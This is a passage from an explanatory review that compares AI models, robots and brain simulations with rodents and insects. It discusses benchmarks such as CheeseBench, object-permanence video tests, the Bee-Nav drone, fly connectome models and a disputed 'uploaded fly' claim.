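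Much of the difficulty was in steering. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then went past it. The instruction not to turn by less than 25 degrees may have contributed. Suppose the food is 15 units away and 12 degrees to the right. If the agent goes straight ahead, it misses by 15 × sin 12° ≈ 3 units, three times its own width. If it turns 25 degrees, which the arena rounds down to 24, it misses by the same distance on the other side. A model could combine a larger turn to the right with a smaller one to the left, but this would use two of its 30 commands for the whole task. Children and competition agents could adjust their course at every moment and had no such limit.

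The models also missed things because they received a picture only after each command finished. A model that turned the agent halfway round could miss food at the agent's side. It could also miss a ball rolling behind a wall, and its failure to find the ball would then be no evidence about object permanence.

### Rodent experiments as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine standard rodent experiments into small grids of text characters, which removes most of the seeing and steering. Five are mazes, such as the radial arm maze, where the animal has to collect all the food from four of eight arms without going back into an arm it has already visited. In the shuttle box, a warning comes before a shock, which the animal can avoid by crossing to the other compartment in time. The other three test lever pressing, preference for a place where the animal received a reward, and memory for a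 symbol over a short delay.

The model receives the grid as text and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay. It gives up to eight actions at a time and can keep a note of up to 500 characters. The instructions are the same for all nine experiments. They tell the model to collect as much reward as possible and offer general advice, such as remembering its position, but do not explain what earns the reward.

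| Subject | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open model tested | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

The averages don't show how much results differed between experiments. In the radial arm maze, none of the six open models succeeded in more than 10% of trials, but Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial. In the shuttle box, by contrast, an open model with 32 billion parameters reached 95%, while most of the seven closed models reached only 10 to 40%. A simple reinforcement-learning program with no language model reached 100% in the shuttle box but failed every trial in the mazes.

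Scores also depend heavily on the settings. Bugaud varied the prompt, the number of past observations and the number of actions per turn for the same 7-billion-parameter model, and its average score ranged from 20% to 57%. The model did better when given only its latest observation than when given the last ten. A low score can therefore be due to the set-up as much as to the model.

### How good the rodent scores are

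Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published learning curves, and no rodent took the tests in this form. He calls the results "order-of-magnitude reference points". In the water maze, researchers measured how far mice swam before they found a platform. Bugaud converted this distance into an estimate that 85% of mice would reach the platform within a step limit. For the memory task, the 80% is the score that the original researchers had set as their criterion. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that had not exercised reached only about 53%. Using the lower figure would reduce the rodents' overall average from 78.9% to 77%.

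The rodents were also scored after several training sessions, while the models had a single run, which favours the rodents. But the models had probably read about water mazes and radial arm mazes during pretraining, which gave them an advantage the rodents lacked.

Bugaud's method of calculating averages favours the models. He drew each grid in three ways (a map, a close-up map centred on the agent and a rough first-person view) and counted only the best result for each experiment. With ten trials per view, luck alone raises such a score. A model with a true success rate of 70% in every view would average 82% on its best view. Using only the map lowers the models' averages by 5 to 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 would then score between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodents.

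The grids also leave out much of what makes the experiments hard for an animal. A mouse in the water maze cannot see the platform and has to use landmarks around the pool to remember where the platform is. In the text version, the platform is a visible symbol on the map, and a program that looks for the symbol and finds a path to it succeeds every time. The star maze also shows its goal, so success in these two mazes may require little more than reading a map. The models also never have to swim, get hungry or pick out a sound.

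However, simplifying a test can remove other ways of passing it. Rats in a radial arm maze may use scent to recognise arms they have already visited, but the text version has no scents. A model needs a record of its past choices to succeed, so the strongest models' results are good evidence that they can keep one for a few dozen steps.

### Hidden objects and changing amounts on video

A model that can follow positions in a text grid may still lose track of what happens in a video. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They showed the models frames from short videos in which someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours liquid into a glass of a different shape or reshapes a lump of dough. The amount stays the same in half of the videos and changes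 in the matching half, for example because the person adds a coin or leaves some liquid behind. The model has to answer whether two amounts are equal and, if not, which is greater.

| Subject | Correct when the amount stays the same | Correct when it changes | Correct on both videos of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
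| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |

A model that always answered "the same" would get every video in the first column right but would never get a pair right. Many models tend to give this answer whatever the video shows. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images, models still chose it between 71% and 86% of the time, depending on what they had answered or should have answered before.

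Guessing among three answers gets both videos in a pair right one time in nine, or 11%, not the 33% that Luo and colleagues treat as chance. The best models are therefore well above chance, though far below people. Of the 112 models, 82 got fewer than 10% of the pairs right.

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video-generating models. Each received a description and the first half of an animation, and had to generate what happens next. In one animation, three balls roll into an opaque tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generated a fourth ball at the exit. In another, a ball lies under the front cup of three on a turntable, which then makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but lifted the cup that was now at the front, where the ball had been. An agent that looks for food where it last saw it would make the same mistake.

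These examples show that the errors occur, but not how often. Raters compared two videos at a time and chose the better one based on object permanence, natural movement and how well the video matched the description. The study therefore ranks the models but gives no pass rate. Seven of the 14 models repaint the frames they receive, so they cannot properly show an event that comes after those frames. This may explain their lower rankings more than any confusion about hidden objects.

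Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on 1.5 million animations of this kind. It came third, and its rating implies that in about 78% of comparisons, raters would prefer it to the next-best model that extends a clip. The test animations were new but used the same 150 scene designs as the training data. Training clearly helps with these scenes, but its effect on unfamiliar ones is unknown. Newborn chicks expect hidden objects to go on existing, but they cannot be compared directly with these models because chicks cannot continue a video.

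### Watching compared with acting

In a video test, the researcher decides what the model sees and the model answers once, whereas an agent in an arena has to look around, and every action changes what it sees next. If each of 20 actions has a 95% chance of going right and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it completes the whole sequence only 36% of the time. Acting can also help, since the agent can move and look again when one view doesn't give it enough information.

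Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ENACT*, tested long sequences without requiring a model to act. They took pictures from the viewpoint of a simulated robot doing household tasks. The model received the first picture and had to sort either the later pictures to match a list of actions, or the actions to match the pictures. This is the share of steps in a correct order:

| Subject and task | Sequences of 3 pictures | Sequences of 10 pictures |
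|---|---|---|
| People, sorting pictures | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5, sorting pictures | 84.6% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorting pictures | 86.1% | 37.0% |
| People, sorting actions | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5, sorting actions | 86.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorting actions | 87.9% | 56.6% |

The shortest sequences have three pictures and the first is given, so a random order of the other two is right at least half the time. Wang and colleagues describe the best models as comparable to people on these sequences, but the steep decline on longer ones is more informative. The decline cannot come from poor steering, because the models only had to write down an order.

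### Perception, control or reasoning

A model that fails to find a hidden ball may not have seen it, may have steered badly, or may have forgotten that it exists. Researchers could find out which by changing one thing at a time:

1. Replace the pictures with a text description of where everything is. If the model now succeeds, the problem was perception.
2. Let the model give a command such as "go behind the left wall" and have a program steer. If that solves the problem, it was control.
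3. Make both changes together. If the model still goes to the wrong wall, the cause is more likely to be memory or reasoning.

Mecattaf and colleagues did none of this, so their results cannot separate the three causes. They suggest letting models control the agent at every moment, or training them on simple navigation first. Such training could matter a lot, since the agents in the Mouse vs. AI competition steered very well after many hours of training in one landscape.

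CheeseBench comes closer to the third step, though with different tasks. Since the strongest models can keep track of the arms they have visited when they receive positions as text, a failure to do so from pictures would suggest a problem with perception or control. Their poor results in the shuttle box have another cause, because smaller models passed with the same view and actions. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models are more cautious about acting before they understand the rewards, so they lose time in trials of only 50 steps. If so, the problem is in how they choose their actions.

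To test whether models can tell if an amount has changed, Luo and colleagues gave 12 models written descriptions instead of video. On liquid and dough, the models' bias reversed from the one they showed with video. They were right in at most 4% of cases where the amount stayed the same and 68 to 80% of those where it changed. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with physical reasoning, not only with vision. However, another vision-language model wrote the descriptions. People checked them, but an accurate description can still leave out an important detail, such as how much liquid remained in the first glass.

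There is also some evidence that models fail to update their initial information. Luo and colleagues examined the internal workings of one model with 7 billion parameters and found that it gave more weight to the first frame when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it detected the change. Showing models more frames did not reliably help, even for the 15 best models.

### Which results may be out of date

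The Animal-AI results are the oldest. Models have improved greatly at reading images and carrying out long tasks since 2024, so current models would probably do much better on the first levels. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether they would also find hidden food or use tools.

CheeseBench is more recent, but the strongest model tested on it already solves most of the experiments, so later models may have little left to gain except in the shuttle box. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly during 2026, which supports this expectation because the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require a player to discover the rules by acting.

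The tests with changing amounts and household sequences used models from 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence about models in late 2026. Still, models may not have caught up on these tasks, even though AI has improved in general. *CogGym* (2026) compares the answers of 50 language models with those of people in 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning. Larger and newer models agree with people more closely, but progress has been much slower than in mathematics and programming. On video experiments, the best model accounts for 43% of the variation in people's answers, while the answers of one half of the people account for 92% of the variation in the other half's. This large gap is consistent with the other results, although agreeing with people is not the same as being correct.

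Zhang and colleagues tested video generators available in September 2026, so the errors they found are the most current. However, a language model that controls an agent may keep track of hidden objects differently from a video generator.

Even if newer models were tested, the animal results in the comparison would still be estimates. Rodent laboratories already run the experiments CheeseBench is based on. They could record whether each animal passes each trial under the same criterion used for the models, ideally with the platform hidden from both animals and models.

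## Robots and simulated nervous systems compared with insects and worms

The text and video tests given to language models don't require them to control a body, as a mouse must to swim to a platform or a bee must to fly home against the wind. Engineers who build robots and neuroscientists who simulate animals have to deal with this problem. They have reproduced several insect abilities one at a time, in some cases with very little memory or very few neurons.

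### The embodied Turing test

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Each species has its own embodied test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel jump through trees. Zador and colleagues recommended working up from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates, because biologists already have detailed data on how these animals move. They wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

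LeCun co-wrote the proposal, which is more precise than his remarks about cats and dogs because it names a species and covers everything the animal does. But it doesn't specify who judges, for how long or in what surroundings. A simulated fly could pass a ten-second test on a flat floor by replaying recorded steps, then fail if the judge tilted the floor. A drone that navigated better than any bee would also fail, because it wouldn't behave like a bee. The test therefore measures how closely a machine's behaviour resembles an animal's, which matters more to a biologist than to someone who wants a useful robot.

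Other researchers have adapted the idea. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) applies it to chicks and to machines raised in the same surroundings. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) also requires a model's internal activity to match recordings from the animal's brain.

### Moravec's paradox and a reply

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old would be hard or even impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with drawing boxes around the cats in a photograph, which they could not do as well as people until the 2010s.

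Moravec argued that evolution has had longer to improve perception and movement than to improve reasoning. Zador and colleagues infer from this that matching animals' perception and movement is most of the work of building general AI, and that going from there to human-level intelligence is a much smaller step. The success of language models in mathematics suggests that reasoning is easier to separate from perception and movement than this argument implies.

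AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* replies that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly study tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, which makes the pattern look like a law. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when it improved dramatically. Most of the ideas behind that improvement already existed in the 1980s, but researchers had lacked suitable chips.

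This is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting, but it doesn't show that an insect's skills are easy to reproduce. The best evidence on that comes from people who have tried to reproduce them.

### A drone that learns the way home

Honeybees can fly several kilometres from the hive and return in an almost straight line. They keep a running total of the directions and distances they have flown, which biologists call path integration. Small errors add up, so near home the bees also rely on views they memorised on short flights before they started foraging.

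In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) gave a small drone the same strategy, in a system they named Bee-Nav. The drone first flies loops around its home and takes 360-degree pictures. Path integration provides the direction and distance home for each picture, and a small neural network learns to predict them from the picture alone. The drone can then fly far beyond this area, return by path integration and use the network to navigate the last few metres.

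Suppose the drone turns back 50 metres from home, and its heading estimate has drifted by 5 degrees. It ends up 50 × sin 5° ≈ 4.4 metres to one side of home. If the network learned the views within 10 metres of home, it can correct the error.

In simulations with the real drone's level of error, 99% of return flights ended inside the learned area if that area covered 3.84% of the total flight area, so the drone can fly about five times as far from home as the edge of the learned area. With a compass, the learned area had to cover only 0.24% of the total, and the drone can fly about twenty times as far. A coarse estimate for honeybees gave 3.4%, close to the drone's figure without a compass, so the bee's much greater range probably depends on more than accurate path integration.

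On real flights, the drone succeeded if it came within half a metre of home:

| Setting | Size of the network | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor arena of 10 by 10 metres, starting at its edge | 3.4 or 42 kB | 100% (48 flights) |
| Outbound flights of 30 to 110 metres | 3.4 kB | 100% |
| Large field, flights over 200 metres, light wind | 42 kB | 80% |
| Large field, flights over 200 metres, strong wind | 42 kB | 50% |

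Overall, the drone got home from 70% of its flights of 200 to 600 metres. The failures came mainly from sun glare and from wind, which forced the drone to lean by up to 30 degrees and so tilted its camera. The field had so few landmarks that the researchers put objects on the ground for the drone to recognise. Ou and colleagues didn't test bees over the same field, so there is no matching figure for them. But a bee with a 70% chance of getting home from each trip would have only a 3% chance of returning from ten in a row. Foragers must do much better than that, at least in the weather they choose to fly in.

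Bee-Nav uses much less memory than map-based navigation. Robots that navigate with detailed maps need hundreds of megabytes, and the most efficient map-based flying robot uses 500 kB to cover 4 by 5 metres. Another robot, with a 9-kB network modelled on the insect mushroom body, found its way home from up to 18 metres outdoors, but it needed GPS during training. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) called the Bee-Nav algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original". The main advance is that the whole strategy works on a real drone over hundreds of metres.

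Bee-Nav saves memory partly because it only guides the drone to one home, whereas a robot with a map can plan a route to any place on it. Unlike insects, the drone can't yet land precisely at home or search systematically if it misses. Its designers also trained most of the networks on a laptop after the learning flight, although training on board the drone worked in the indoor arena.

The researchers did not compare the drone's energy use with a bee's. The drone carries a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that typically draws several watts. That is hundreds of thousands of times the power used by a bee's whole brain, roughly estimated at 10 microwatts. The networks might also run on a much simpler chip, so the method may need less power than the Raspberry Pi draws.

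### How movement helps a small network to see

Bees have poor eyesight, and they often fly slowly past a pattern at close range before they choose it. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, simulated a bee's eye and brain to find out what this movement contributes. (MaBouDi also led the 2021 experiments on whether honeybees use number.)

The simulated eye takes five overlapping snapshots as it moves from left to right. The next layers of neurons pass them on with different delays, so all five reach a neuron in the lobula, a visual area of the insect brain, at the same time. This lets a lobula neuron respond to a bar at a particular angle as the bar crosses the view. The network learned these preferences from 50,000 patches of flower and landscape pictures, without any reward. A further stage, modelled on the mushroom bodies, learned from reward and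 punishment which patterns to choose.

The researchers trained the model to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, a task that real bumblebees can do. Guessing gives 50%:

| How the model looked at the pattern | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Scanned the lower left corner | at least 98% |
| Scanned the lower half | at least 96% |
| Scanned three times as fast | 70% |
| Scanned the whole pattern | 60 to 63% |
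| Did not move | 60% |

The model was worse at distinguishing the two signs when it scanned the whole pattern than when it scanned the lower half. A scan of the whole pattern activated many of the same lobula neurons for both signs, while a scan of the lower half activated fewer neurons and produced responses that were easier to tell apart. Real bees also concentrate on the lower part of these patterns.

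The standard model had 50 lobula neurons, but 36 were enough to beat chance, even at telling human faces apart. In the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the numbers "staggeringly small". But these counts leave out most of the model, including the learning stage and the 5,625 simulated light sensors and hundreds of other neurons that provide the lobula neurons' input.

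The researchers also chose the scanning path, based on what they had seen bees do, whereas a bee has to control its own flight. The model failed at one task that bees can learn, recognising a pattern by the arrangement of differently angled lines in its four quarters. It could detect the lines but not combine them into a whole.

### Wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly

Researchers can also try to simulate a whole animal instead of copying one ability. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes two approaches. An embodied digital twin is trained to reproduce an animal's recorded behaviour and brain activity. A biophysically detailed model starts from the anatomy of the nervous system.

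The best-known candidate for the anatomical approach is *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. A project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal, but nobody has yet shown a simulated worm that does everything a real one does. A connectome records which neurons connect and at how many points, but it doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another, how learning changes the connection, or which hormones are altering the whole circuit at a given moment.

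The fruit fly has a much larger nervous system to simulate. According to Preserving Hope's blog essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of the adult fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model in which each neuron follows a very simple rule. Incoming pulses raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

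For example, suppose each pulse adds 3 units, the threshold is 5, and half of the voltage leaks away between pulses. The voltage reaches 3 after the first pulse, 4.5 after the second and 5.25 after the third, so the neuron fires. If the pulses come half as often, three quarters of the voltage leaks away between them. The voltage then stays below 4, so the neuron never fires.

With this rule and the connectome, the model predicted which neurons respond to particular sensations and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. Lappalainen and colleagues built a separate model of 64 types of neuron that detect motion. They used the connectome to fix the connections and trained the rest of the network on a visual task. Its predictions matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments. Both results show that a circuit's wiring contains a lot of information about its function.

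Shiu's model leaves out most of what makes a fly's behaviour change from one hour to the next. It omits the shapes of neurons and has almost nothing to represent hunger, mating, hormones or learning. A real fly that has just eaten reacts to sugar differently from a hungry one, but the model cannot represent this difference.

### Simulated bodies

Other groups have concentrated on the body. *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes the university's NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body with eyes and antennae. The body has 87 joints, and its shape comes from X-ray scans of a real fly.

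The American research campus Janelia describes its own simulated fly in *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*. The fly walks, flies along complex paths and uses its eyes to steer. An artificial neural network trained on recordings of real flies controls its movements. This is probably the closest anyone has come to passing part of the embodied Turing test, but the network learned by copying the same movements a judge would use to compare it with a real fly. A harder test would be a situation missing from the recordings, such as walking with a damaged leg.

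Work on rats has followed a similar course. Josh Merel and colleagues published a virtual rodent in 2019, and *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) builds on that work. No complete wiring diagram of a rat's brain exists to connect to a simulated body.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats, while dots representing its brain flicker beside it. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Its chief executive went further and wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

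Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It says the team joined Shiu's brain model to the NeuroMechFly body. When the fly touches food or virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates that activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs.

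A real fly has over 1,000 of these command-carrying neurons, but the team used only a few and chose by hand how they should affect the body. The model of the visual system also runs, but it hardly affects what the fly does, so Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat decorative". The body cannot yet escape from an approaching threat, although the brain model contains neurons for this. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which may be too slow for some behaviours. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, or three times between updates.

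Preserving Hope adds that the simulation lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated steps. The essay's strongest objection is that the video would look much the same if a short list of rules replaced the brain model, telling the body to groom when it was dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. The video therefore can't show that the connectome is responsible for the behaviour.

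Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which repeats the claim in its promoters' words, says Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The model had no body, so the figure can at most describe predictions about neurons involved in movement, not the share of a fly's movements that the model reproduced.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success. Researchers could check the model by scrambling its connections and seeing whether the virtual fly still behaves normally. They could also switch off the same neuron in the model and in living flies, then compare the changes in behaviour. A set of rules written to produce the video would not predict the results of such experiments.

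### Combining the abilities

Machines and simulations can now do several things that insects do, including finding their way home, recognising patterns, walking, steering in flight and responding to food or dust. No single system combines these abilities at close to an insect's level. Eon's simulated fly has senses, a brain model and a body, but the brain model only selects among a few movements that the body's controllers can already produce, and it does not learn from experience.

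Combining the abilities in one robot would take more than installing several programs, because the abilities affect one another. The Bee-Nav drone had a small version of this problem when it leaned to stay on course in the wind and the lean spoiled the pictures it needed for navigation. A foraging bee has to steer while scanning a flower, keep track of the way home during every turn, and remember whether this kind of flower contained nectar.

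A direct test would be to put an artificial bee in an unfamiliar meadow where only one kind of flower contains sugar, then move the sugar to another kind after a day. Researchers could measure how much sugar it brought home and how often it got lost, and compare the results with those of real bees in the same meadow. Zador and colleagues expect that once someone has faithfully reproduced the behaviour of one species, adapting the system to others may be straightforward. This remains untested because no one has yet reproduced the behaviour of any species that faithfully, even the worm with 302 neurons.
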